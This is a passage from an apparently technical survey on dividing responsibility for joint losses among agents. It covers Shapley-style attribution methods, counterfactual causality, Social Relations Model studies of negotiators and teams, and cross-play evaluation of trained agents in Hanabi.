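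Triantafyllou and colleagues designed the last method, average participation, themselves. It uses the idea of a pivotal agent, one that would add something to at least one group. For each group, the method takes the amount the group could have repaired and divides it equally among the group's pivotal members. It then averages the results over all the groups. Two agents form three groups (each agent alone and both together), so if both agents are pivotal,

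β1 = (Δ1 + Δ/2)/3.

In the mixed game, agent 1's share is (6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 and agent 2's is (2 + 5)/3 = 2.33, which leaves 4 of the 10 unassigned.

| Game | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley and Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One can repair | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 6.67, 0 |
| Either can repair | 10, 10 | any split of 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Both must change | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 1.67, 1.67 |
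| Mixed | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 7, 3 | 3.67, 2.33 |

Average participation distinguishes the two middle games, since it assigns the whole loss in one and a third of it in the other. But its figure for the first game is hard to defend. Agent 1 could have repaired the whole loss, yet a third of it goes unassigned, only because the average includes the group consisting of agent 2 alone, which could have repaired nothing.

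The next table lists which properties hold for any number of agents.

| Property | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| Validity | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rationality | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
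| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

### When doing better raises an agent's share

The Shapley value's lack of performance monotonicity matters most to anyone who wants to use the shares as an incentive. Performance monotonicity fails in the following small game, where the agents share the payoff.

| | Agent 2 plays x | Agent 2 plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 4 | 5 |
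| Agent 1 plays b | 10 | 0 |

Agent 1 plays a throughout. At first agent 2 plays x, so the pair gets 4 and loses 6. Agent 1 could have recovered all 6 by playing b, and agent 2 could have recovered 1 by playing y. Agent 2's Shapley share is (6 + 1 − 6)/2 = 0.5.

Now agent 2 switches to y, which raises the payoff to 5 and lowers the loss to 5. Neither agent can now improve the result alone, so both repairs are zero and the agents split the loss equally. Agent 2's share rises from 0.5 to 2.5, even though it made the best possible response to agent 1's action. Agent 1's share falls from 5.5 to 2.5, even though its action didn't change.

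Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity all at once. Their proof uses a game in which each agent picks 0, 1 or 2.

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 picks 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 picks 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both agents pick 0, they lose 2. Either could have avoided the whole loss by picking 2, so symmetry and efficiency give each a share of 1. If agent 1 picks 1 instead, the payoff rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. The payoff is now 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so invariance sets agent 2's share to zero, and efficiency puts the whole 1.1 on agent 1. Agent 1's share has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though its choice improved the payoff, which violates performance monotonicity.

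Any method must therefore give up at least part of one of these properties. Marginal contribution gives up efficiency, and the Shapley value gives up performance monotonicity. Splitting every loss in half satisfies both, as well as symmetry, but it breaks invariance because it assigns part of the loss to an agent that could not have helped. Average participation satisfies only weaker forms of efficiency and performance monotonicity. Its weaker form of monotonicity guarantees that an improvement never raises an agent's share as long as the same agents remain pivotal. In the game with x and y, agent 2's share under this method falls from 1.33 to 0.83, as we would want. In the proof game, agent 2 stops being pivotal, so this guarantee does not apply. If we change every 0.9 in that game to 0.1, agent 1's share under average participation rises from 1 to 1.27.

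### The actual partner and the best possible partner

We can see what causes the trouble by splitting agent 2's Shapley share into two halves:

β2 = ½Δ2 + ½(Δ − Δ1).

Δ2 is what agent 2 could have recovered with its actual partner. Δ − Δ1 is the loss that would have remained if the partner had responded as well as possible to agent 2's policy. The Shapley value therefore averages agent 2's shortfall with its actual partner and its shortfall with the best possible one. Action x fell short by 1 with the actual partner but would have lost nothing with the best possible one, which would have played b. Action y lost nothing with the actual partner but would have lost 5 even with the best possible one.

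Triantafyllou and colleagues treat this as a failure of incentives, which is right if the partner is fixed. If a developer's agent will always face an agent 1 that plays a, the developer should want their own agent to play y, and should use unilateral repair.

The Shapley value has an advantage for someone who can change both agents. Suppose each agent tries to minimize its own share of the loss. Agent 2's share is smaller with x whatever agent 1 plays. Once agent 2 plays x, agent 1 can cut its share from 5.5 to 0 by playing b, and the pair gets 10. Under unilateral repair, neither agent has a reason to switch from a and y, which give the pair 5.

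This doesn't always work. When neither Whiff nor Poof pushes the button, each has a Shapley share of 2. Pushing alone would raise Whiff's share to 3, so neither would start pushing.

### Two experiments

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a simulation where two agents steer one figure across an eight-by-eight grid. Agent 1 chooses a move at each step. Agent 2 can override it, for a small penalty, with the move that would be best if one agent had sole control. Some squares carry heavy penalties, which agent 1 sometimes ignores. Agent 2 learned its policy from a model of how often agent 1 follows the best route, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy.

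Agent 2 does best with its actual partner when its model is correct, so a performance-monotonic method must give agent 2 its lowest share of the loss in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index gave agent 2 a lower share when its model was wrong. The two halves of the formula suggest why. An agent 2 that overrides too seldom does slightly worse with its careless partner, but it would lose less to needless overrides if that partner made no mistakes.

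The other experiment varied how many agents had to change. Four agents move through a graph with an upper and a lower level, and each picks a level in every step. The agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The team earns a point if the weights on the lower level add up to at least a threshold and loses a point if they don't. All four agents always choose the upper level. With thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10, at least one, two, three and four agents, respectively, have to change to the lower level for the team to earn a point.

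A group either meets the threshold in every step or never does, so we can calculate what percentage of the loss each method assigns in total.

| Threshold | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

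The researchers' results follow this pattern. Only the Shapley value always assigned the full amount.

As with two agents, however, its individual shares don't indicate how many agents had to change. Each agent gets a quarter of the loss at a threshold of 1, where any of them could have repaired it, and at a threshold of 10, where all four had to change. At a threshold of 7, the agent with weight 4 gets 58%, the agent with weight 3 gets 25%, and the other two get 8% each. All four behaved identically, so these differences reflect only how much each could have contributed.

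### When the evaluator has to guess the policies

So far the evaluator has known each agent's policy. In practice it often has only a record of past behaviour, which fits many policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a property named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to make one innocent person suffer. A method is Blackstone consistent if it never gives an agent a larger share of the loss when the policies are uncertain than it would if the evaluator knew them.

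They compare three ways of calculating Shapley shares under uncertainty. The game with x and y shows how the methods differ. Suppose the evaluator knows that agent 1 plays a but doesn't know whether agent 2 plays x or y.

| Evaluator's approach | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| Guess x | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Guess y | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Assume whichever policy gives the pair the higher payoff (y) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
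| Take each agent's lowest possible share | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A single best guess can be wrong in either direction. If the evaluator assumes the higher payoff, validity is guaranteed because it can never overstate the total loss. But if agent 2 is actually playing x, its share of the loss is 2.5 when it should be 0.5. Only the last approach is Blackstone consistent, and it assigns only 3 of a loss that is at least 5.

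The experiments showed the same trade-off. Best guesses typically assigned agents too much of the loss, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone-consistent version never assigned too much, but it assigned less of the loss as the uncertainty grew. It also took about 92 seconds of computing time on the graph, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary Shapley calculation.

The researchers then made all five methods Blackstone consistent and compared them. Average participation stayed closest to the shares it would have assigned under full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more of the loss. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned nothing even when the uncertainty was small. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that giving agents the benefit of every doubt also gives them less reason to improve, because they bear less of the loss.

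### From average performance to single decisions

All these methods divide an expected loss, averaged over possible outcomes. But when a patient dies, the hospital's staff want to know which decisions led to that death. Much of Triantafyllou and Radanovic's later work addresses how to attribute a single outcome to particular decisions.

The first question is which actions count as causes. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) give the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. A leading definition of causation, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the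 wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

The paper's own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set counts as a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when it chose. Otherwise, the action is only a background condition. For the same reason, we rerun a partner in repeated games instead of just replaying its logged actions.

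The paper also corrects an oddity in the degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink, but would have tried again later if it had passed up this chance. Two actions would have to change to save the victim, so the usual rule gives this assassin a degree of ½. The rule gives a degree of 1 to an assassin who would not have tried again, so being more determined to kill halves the responsibility. The new rule gives both assassins a degree of 1.

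In a team version of the card game Goofspiel, correcting the standard definitions of cause changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. Even a simple drawn game with five cards per player had 19 different minimal sets of changes that would have won it. Searching for them all quickly becomes impractical, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) developed a search that works within a fixed computing budget, described in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*. It almost always beat simpler searches on three card games. But when the evaluator could not infer the chance events behind an outcome, the estimate was sometimes poor even with unlimited computing.

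Another problem is that one agent's action often matters because of how another responds to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because the treatment was better, or because it was so odd that the clinician would have overridden it. To isolate the clinician's part, the researchers keep the AI's actual recommendations in effect and have the clinician act as though the AI had made the other one.

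In one simulated case from *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), treatment failed, but it would have succeeded with a probability of 82% if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 54% of that effect runs through the patient's condition and 46% through what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the second part between the two agents, because their separate effects do not add up to their combined effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum of the separate effects differed from the combined effect by up to 95%.

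On this account, a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later responses would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10, rather than all of it. The Shapley value here divides the effect of a single decision, which is narrower than the pair's loss. Surprisingly, the method can also assign no share to an agent that only communicates. In another test, a language model gave instructions to two agents on a grid. Its share was zero because it could not act on the grid itself, even though it changed its instructions in response to what one of the agents did.

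### A different reference gives different shares

Like unilateral repair, the Shapley value needs a reference policy. The calculations above replace the policy of an agent or group with whatever would have done best given the others' policies. The evaluator could instead replace each agent's action with its part in the best pair, b and x. When the agents play a and y, switching only agent 1 to b lowers the payoff by 5, and switching only agent 2 to x lowers it by 1. Agent 1's share of the loss is then 0.5 and agent 2's is 4.5, whereas using best replies gave 2.5 each.

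Researchers who use the Shapley value to train agents often choose a simpler reference. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021), the evaluator is a neural network that predicts the team's total reward. The method replaces some agents' actions with a default action and records how much the prediction changes. It samples groups of agents at random instead of testing every group. Agents trained this way did better than those trained with earlier methods in the video game StarCraft II, with the widest margins on the hardest tasks. This credit measures what an agent contributed compared with the default, so it is a poor measure of how far the agent fell short of its best. *Agents that Matter* (2026) tests the Shapley value and several related methods on teams of language-model agents.

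A poorly chosen reference can also excuse bad conduct. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at a junction. One ran a stop sign, but nothing else that driver could have done would have prevented the crash. The other obeyed every rule, but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. Judging by outcomes alone gives the law-abiding driver the larger share of the blame, which Triantafyllou and colleagues take as a limit of judging by consequences. An evaluator can at least avoid blaming that driver by allowing only lawful policies as replacements.

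### When the agents have separate payoffs

The framework so far assumes that the agents share one reward. If each has its own payoff, the evaluator has to supply a single measure of loss, such as lost surplus or FLAW, because the Shapley value can divide only one quantity at a time. The evaluator also has to decide whether a replacement may leave the replaced agent worse off.

For mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the Shapley shares are 2 and 2 under all three rules in the previous section, because the agents are in identical positions. Lopsided outcomes are more informative, so suppose agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects. They get 0 and 5, and the lost surplus is 1.

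| Rule for replacements | Loss to divide | Δ1, Δ2 | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent may end up worse off | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| An agent replaced alone may not end up worse off | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| No replacement may leave either agent worse off | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Only agent 2 could have recovered the lost point, by cooperating, and this would have lowered its own payoff by 2. If the evaluator accepts that sacrifice, the whole loss is assigned to agent 2. The middle rule is an easy mistake to make. It excuses agent 2 from making the sacrifice alone but still counts the sacrifice when both agents change, so it assigns half the loss to agent 1, which cooperated and got nothing. An evaluator that protects agents from losing out should protect them in every replacement. The loss to divide is then the Pareto gap, which is zero here.

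Agents with their own payoffs may also change their behaviour once they know how an evaluator will divide the loss. Mu and Najib model this with two cars that each aim to save time and avoid responsibility for a crash. They show how to compute strategies that neither car would benefit from changing, given both aims.

Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024), in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, ask which division of the loss leads agents to behave best. They study a chain of firms in which one failure makes every later firm fail. Each firm decides beforehand how much to spend on preventing its own failure. They prove that making the firm that fails first pay for everything can be arbitrarily wasteful. If the largest losses come at the end of the chain, the earlier firms may together spend more on prevention than the losses total.

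Every efficient rule in their model makes later firms pay part of the loss because they might have failed anyway. Suppose a supplier's failure costs 10 directly and causes a manufacturer to fail, which costs another 100. If the manufacturer would otherwise have had a 60% chance of succeeding, the supplier should pay 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 70 and the manufacturer the remaining 40. The supplier then pays only for the harm it can expect to prevent, so it has no reason to spend more on prevention than the pair would want.

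## Individual effects and pair effects in studies of people

Researchers can seldom calculate unilateral repair or Shapley values for people, because they cannot write down a person's policy or rerun a conversation from the start. Psychologists instead observe the same person with several partners. If a negotiator's deals go badly with everyone, the negotiator is probably part of the cause, but if they go badly with only one partner, the cause is more likely to be the combination of the two people.

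The standard design is the round robin, in which every member of a group meets every other member, so a group of four has six pairs and a group of ten has 45. When people have fixed roles, such as buyer and seller, researchers can use a block design, in which every buyer meets every seller but no other buyer.

### Splitting a result into its parts

The psychologist David Kenny and his colleagues developed the Social Relations Model for data of this kind in the late 1970s. It treats the result that person a gets with partner p as a sum of five parts:

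y_ap = μ + α_a + β_p + γ_ap + ε

- μ is the overall mean.
- α_a is the actor effect, meaning how far a's results tend to lie above or below the mean, whoever the partner is.
- β_p is the partner effect, meaning how far other people's results tend to rise or fall when they meet p.
- γ_ap is the pair effect, meaning what is special about a's results with p.
- ε is error, such as luck on the day or a mistake in measurement.

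Gin, Sim and colleagues (2019), in *A Dyadic IRT Model*, illustrate three effects with physical attraction. The actor effect is how attractive *a* tends to find people, the partner effect is how attractive people tend to find *p*, and the pair effect is how much *a* is drawn to *p* in particular. In speed-dating data, they found mutual attraction that the participants' individual qualities could not explain.

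Suppose the average profit in a negotiation is 20, a usually makes 5 more than average, and people who negotiate with p usually make 3 less. We would expect a to make 22 when negotiating with p. If a makes 26, the extra 4 is the pair effect plus error.

Researchers usually want to know how much each part contributes to the variation in results. They estimate this from the covariance between results, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together. The table gives an invented example in which the total variance is 10.

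| Results compared | What they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| One person with two different partners | Actor effect | 3 |
| Two different people with the same partner | Partner effect | 1 |
| One person with the same partner, twice | Actor, partner and pair effects | 8 |

Actor effects therefore account for 30% of the variance and partner effects for 10%. If each pair had met only once, the last row would be missing, and the other 60% could be pair effects, error or a mix of both. The second meeting lets us separate them: the variance of the pair effects is 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, and the remaining 2 is error.

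Published "pair" shares sometimes include error. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Tutorial*, analyse which coworkers employees of a high-tech firm turn to for advice. About 14% of the variance came from how many coworkers an employee asked. The rest was split almost equally between how sought-after each coworker was and the particular pair. But the survey recorded each choice only once, so the pair's share also includes any chance variation in the answers.

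A second meeting between the same two people is not an independent repeat of the first, because they remember the first. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate in two rounds. Those who felt better about the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even after controlling for the money made in the first. Developers of software agents can avoid this problem by clearing the agents' memory between runs.

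Gin and colleagues instead use several questions about each meeting. This separates the pair effect from errors in single answers, but a bad mood that spoiled the whole meeting would still look like a pair effect.

### Three agents with the same average

The model needs some adjustment before it can describe a joint loss. Koster and colleagues caution that it is not well suited to symmetric data, and a joint loss is symmetric, since A's loss with B is the same number as B's loss with A. There is then no way to tell an actor effect from a partner effect. A simpler version gives each agent a single individual effect:

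loss = overall mean + individual effect of agent 1 + individual effect of agent 2 + pair effect + error

Suppose three programs arrange deliveries. A writes dates with the day first, B writes them with the month first, and C confirms every date. Two copies of A understand each other perfectly, as do two copies of B, but A and B misread each other's dates and lose 8. Any pair that includes C loses 4 because of its confirmations. We assume there is no error in these figures.

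| | with A | with B | with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three agents average 4, which is also the overall mean, so every individual effect is zero. All the variation comes from pair effects. A with B loses 4 more than the individual effects predict, while A with A and B with B lose 4 less. Replacing A with a second copy of B in the A–B pair would recover the whole loss of 8, even though the two agents have the same average. This is because unilateral repair, like the interaction term in the Shapley calculation, depends on a reference policy, while individual and pair effects depend on averages over partners.

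Without the self-pairings, A and B each average 6, C still averages 4, and the overall mean is 5.33. C now looks like the best agent, although no program has changed.

Even these averages need a correction, because each agent has faced a different set of partners. If A tends to cause large losses, B and C each have A as a partner, but A does not. The usual correction for a round robin of three doubles each agent's distance from the overall mean of 5.33, which gives individual effects of +1.33 for A and B and −2.67 for C. Adding the mean and the two individual effects reproduces all three losses exactly; for A and B, 5.33 + 1.33 + 1.33 = 8. The pair effects are therefore all zero, and the correction has attributed to individuals variation that lay entirely in the pairs.

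With only three agents, the pair effects always come out as zero, whatever the losses are, because three pair losses are just enough to determine the mean and the individual effects. A fourth agent adds three more pairs but only one more individual effect, so the pair effects can be nonzero.

Studies of people always leave out self-pairings, since nobody can negotiate with themselves. People who evaluate software agents can include self-pairings, and can also add duplicates of an agent to the table. Both choices change the averages.

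### Are some negotiators better than others?

Researchers long believed that individual differences had little influence on how negotiations turn out. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, trace this belief to an early review based on limited data. They combined the results of many studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits did predict outcomes. But a study of traits can detect only the effects of the traits it measures, while a round robin measures how consistently a person does well, whatever the reason.

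Hillary Anger Elfenbein, who studies organisational behaviour at Washington University in St. Louis, ran a study with colleagues in 2008. According to the Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, nearly 150 MBA students completed a set of surveys, then split into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group in a different simulation each time, such as a merger or a car purchase. The researchers scored how much value each student claimed and created.

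Consistent differences between individuals explained 46% of the variation in these objective scores and 19% of the variation in subjective results, meaning how the negotiators felt about the deal and each other.

The remaining 54% of the objective variation mixes pair effects with luck and with how well each student suited the particular simulation. This is because each pair met only once, in a simulation that neither member used with anyone else in the group.

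Ten years later, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, used twins to approximate having the same pair meet twice with no memory of the first meeting. They recruited 124 sets of twins at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and had them haggle over imaginary used furniture for cash prizes of $1 to $20 (WashU, *Twin peeks*, 2018). Four sets of twins took part at a time, with one twin from each set in each of two tents. If Anna negotiated with Ben in one tent, Anna's twin negotiated with Ben's twin in the other, and the researchers treated the two results as two meetings of one pair.

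Twins tended to do about equally well, which is evidence of individual effects. If Anna struggled with Ben more than with others, her twin also tended to struggle more with Ben's twin, which is evidence of pair effects. Pair effects explained more of the variation in economic outcomes than individual differences did, but for subjective outcomes, individual differences explained more than twice as much as pair effects.

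The study probably understates pair effects because twins are imperfect stand-ins for their siblings. A pair effect shows up in this design only if both twins resemble their siblings in whatever made the pairing easy or hard.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies' findings on subjective outcomes may be compatible, since both would hold if individual differences explained 19% and pair effects 8%. The economic outcomes are harder to reconcile. For pair effects to outweigh individual differences in the 2008 study, they would have to make up more than 46 of the remaining 54 percentage points, leaving less than 8 for luck.

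The difference between the tasks is the most likely explanation. The students' simulations gave them chances to create value as well as claim it, so somebody who was good at finding trades could do well with almost anyone. The twins only had to agree on a price, so they had no use for that skill, and how two particular people got on may have mattered more. The samples differed too, with business students in one study and visitors to a festival in the other. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would have to give both tasks to the same people.

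In a later round-robin study, *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) examined negotiators' behaviour rather than their outcomes. They put people in groups of four and coded a comprehensive set of their behaviours with each partner. Actor effects were extensive, meaning people behaved in much the same way with every partner. Partner effects were moderate, meaning some people consistently drew a certain behaviour out of others. The two members of a pair also tended to behave alike.

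These findings are compatible with large pair effects on results, because the same behaviour can lead to different results with different partners. In the example with the dates, A does the same thing in every meeting and loses anything from 0 to 8. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, builds this into a model of how two people's characteristics combine. A cooperative offer may start a collaboration with one partner and invite exploitation by another. Her model also includes how people choose each other, form expectations of each other, bring out each other's traits, and imitate or complement each other's behaviour. She argues that studies of one negotiator's traits have underestimated individual differences because the unmeasured partner adds so much noise.

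Similarity between partners is one source of pair effects. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016) found that negotiations went more smoothly between people with similar levels of agreeableness and extraversion. A person's own level of either trait predicts such an effect poorly, because the effect also depends on the partner's level.

### What one negotiator gets and what the pair loses

These studies mostly divide up the variation in what each negotiator obtained, which can be almost unrelated to the pair's loss. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 60 for a sofa and a buyer would pay up to 100. The seller gains 10 and the buyer 30 at a price of 70, and these gains are reversed at 90. The joint surplus is 40 at either price, so no surplus is lost. The pair loses surplus only if it fails to agree, and then it loses all 40.

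Only 5% of the twins' negotiations ended without a deal, so nearly all the variation in their economic outcomes came from how the money was split. The study is good evidence that bargaining power depends on the pairing, but it provides little evidence about who causes a joint loss.

The Social Relations Model can still help, because adding up the two negotiators' results gives the joint surplus:

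y_12 + y_21 = 2μ + (α_1 + β_1) + (α_2 + β_2) + (γ_12 + γ_21) + errors

A negotiator's individual effect on the joint surplus is thus the sum of the actor effect (what they add to their own result) and the partner effect (what they add to their partner's result). The next table gives three invented examples.

| Negotiator | Effect on own result (α) | Effect on partner's result (β) | Effect on joint surplus |
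|---|---|---|---|
| Drives a hard bargain | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Finds good trades | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Bluffs until deals collapse | −1 | −3 | −4 |

The hard bargainer has the best results of the three but no effect on the pair's loss. A study of individual results would rank this person first, and a customer hiring a negotiator might reasonably do the same. Someone trying to reduce joint losses should prefer the second negotiator.

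Working this out requires the correlation between actor effects and partner effects as well as their variances. In the earlier example, the variances were 3 and 1. If the correlation is 1, so that people who do well for themselves also help their partners, the individual effects on the joint surplus have a variance of about 7.5. If the correlation is −1, so that people do well at their partners' expense, the variance is only about 0.5. Gin and colleagues' version of the model includes this correlation, so researchers with round-robin data could also report effects on the joint surplus.

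Experiments that measured joint gains directly have found evidence of both individual and pair effects. Cognitive ability made no difference when people bargained over a fixed amount, but it clearly helped when there were trades to discover. The mix of motives in a pair also mattered. Pairs with one cooperative and one self-interested negotiator made higher profits than pairs of two cooperative or two self-interested people, mainly because they did more problem-solving. The difference between partners helped in this case, whereas similarity helped in the study by Wilson and colleagues. Neither experiment measured what fraction of the joint loss was due to individuals, so there is no established equivalent of the 46% for joint losses.

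### The same partners for everyone

Research on teams comes closer to the quantity we want, because teammates share a single result. One way to isolate a person's contribution is to give everyone identical teammates. The OECD did this in 2015, when its PISA programme tested collaborative problem-solving among 15-year-olds in many countries. Each student worked with scripted computer partners, so no student could gain or lose by being assigned better or worse teammates. Evaluators test language models with scripted partners for the same reason.

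The score from this design cannot separate the individual effect from the pair effect for that particular script. Among the three delivery programs, A comes first if the standard partner is a copy of A, comes last if it is B, and ties with the others if it is C. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since each repetition would include the same pair effect.

### Random partners

The alternative is to randomly assign each person to several teams. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, tested people's individual skills, used the scores to predict how well each team would do, and checked who consistently caused their teams to beat the predictions. For instance, if someone's three teams were predicted to score 50, 60 and 55 but scored 54, 63 and 60, those teams beat their predictions by 4 points on average. The teammates could explain one such result, but it is unlikely that every random set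 of teammates would be unusually good.

Weidmann and Deming call these people team players. They scored higher on a test of social intelligence but did not differ from others in IQ, personality, education or gender. Social skills, which the researchers measured by combining the test with the team-player effect, improved team performance about as much as IQ did. The researchers also found some evidence that team players get their teammates to try harder. If so, part of a team player's contribution comes through their teammates' effort, and an evaluator who looked only at who did what would credit that part to the teammates.

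This design measures individual effects on a joint result without requiring everyone to work with everyone else. It does not measure pair effects, which average out over enough randomly assigned teams. If two people work terribly together, that would add a little noise to each of their scores, but the scores would not show that the pairing was the cause.

The same approach works for managers. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned managers to multiple teams, controlled for individual skill, and found that managers' contributions matter greatly for team success.

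### Random people against standard AI partners

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) compared the two designs. Each of 249 leaders solved six puzzles with randomly assigned human teams and six with teams of language-model agents. Half the leaders worked with humans first and half with the agents first, so that practice would not favour either test.

In each puzzle, a leader and three followers had to diagnose a problem such as a faulty machine. Each member held some clues that the others did not, and no one could solve the puzzle alone. The leader questioned the followers and then gave a probability for each of five possible answers. For example, if the clues ruled out three answers and left the other two equally likely, the right response was 50% for each of those two.

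Replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations. Squaring this figure implies that differences between leaders accounted for roughly 42% of the variation in team scores. Leaders a standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those a standard deviation below solved 10%. Most of the effect remained after the researchers allowed for the leaders' puzzle-solving skill, fluid intelligence and typing speed.

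This is a large individual effect on a shared result, but the task gave leaders unusual power over that result. They decided whom to ask, managed the time and chose the answer. Two negotiators of equal standing might show smaller individual effects and larger pair effects.

Leaders who did well with AI followers generally did well with people too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for the noise in each test. Among leaders with equal puzzle-solving and other measured skills, the corrected correlation was 0.69. In both tests, successful leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, while the number of words exchanged made no difference.

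The AI followers were less sensitive to emotion than the human ones. Leaders who expressed more positive feelings did better with people but not with the AI followers, and skill at reading emotions was somewhat more closely related to success with people than with the AI followers. Some leaders also said strong human followers were better at filtering information and occasionally suggested how to approach a puzzle. Weidmann and colleagues did not try to make the AI followers' behaviour as varied as people's, so their AI test could not detect a leader who does well with talkative followers and badly with quiet ones.

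## Cross-play among trained agents and the choice of partners

Researchers testing software agents can fill in every cell of a table like the one for the three delivery programs, including those that pair an agent with itself. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which agents play a game many times and gradually shift towards actions that earn more.

### The cross-play matrix

To build a cross-play matrix, researchers train several pairs of agents on the same game. Each training run starts from a different random seed, a number that fixes the initial settings and the chance events of training. Agents from different runs never play together during training. Afterward, the researchers pair every agent 1 with every agent 2. The cell in row i and column j holds the average payoff when agent 1 from run i plays with agent 2 from run j.

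The diagonal cells are self-play, because both agents come from the same run, and all the other cells are cross-play. The usual summary is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells. A large difference means agents rely on habits that only their own training partner shares.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues compared agents in matrices of this kind in 2017. The name "cross-play" comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), where "zero-shot" means that the partners have never met before. They studied Hanabi, a card game in which two players score up to 25 points by building stacks of cards in the right order, but each sees only the other's hand and has to rely on hints. They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading method at the time, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged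 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Either rule works well between two agents that share it.

Hu and colleagues also recalculated the cross-play average without the worst agent. That agent appears in 22 of the 132 cross-play cells, so we can use the two averages to work out its average score with the other eleven agents.

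| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent | Worst agent with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 | 0.0 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 | 0.5 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 | 0.5 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 | 20.0 |

With plain SAD, removing the worst agent makes little difference because almost every pair fails. With the extra task, which has agents predict whether a card is playable, a single agent accounts for about half of the gap. That share depends on which partners were tested. Self-play scores in this group were all close to 24, so the agent played well with a partner that shared its conventions. If the test had included eleven agents like it and only one of the others, that other agent would have come last.

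Hu and colleagues explain their training method, Other-Play, with a simpler game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but agents from another run have probably settled on a different one. Other-Play shuffles the interchangeable options separately for each agent during training. The agents then can't settle on one of the nine, so they learn to pull the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colours.

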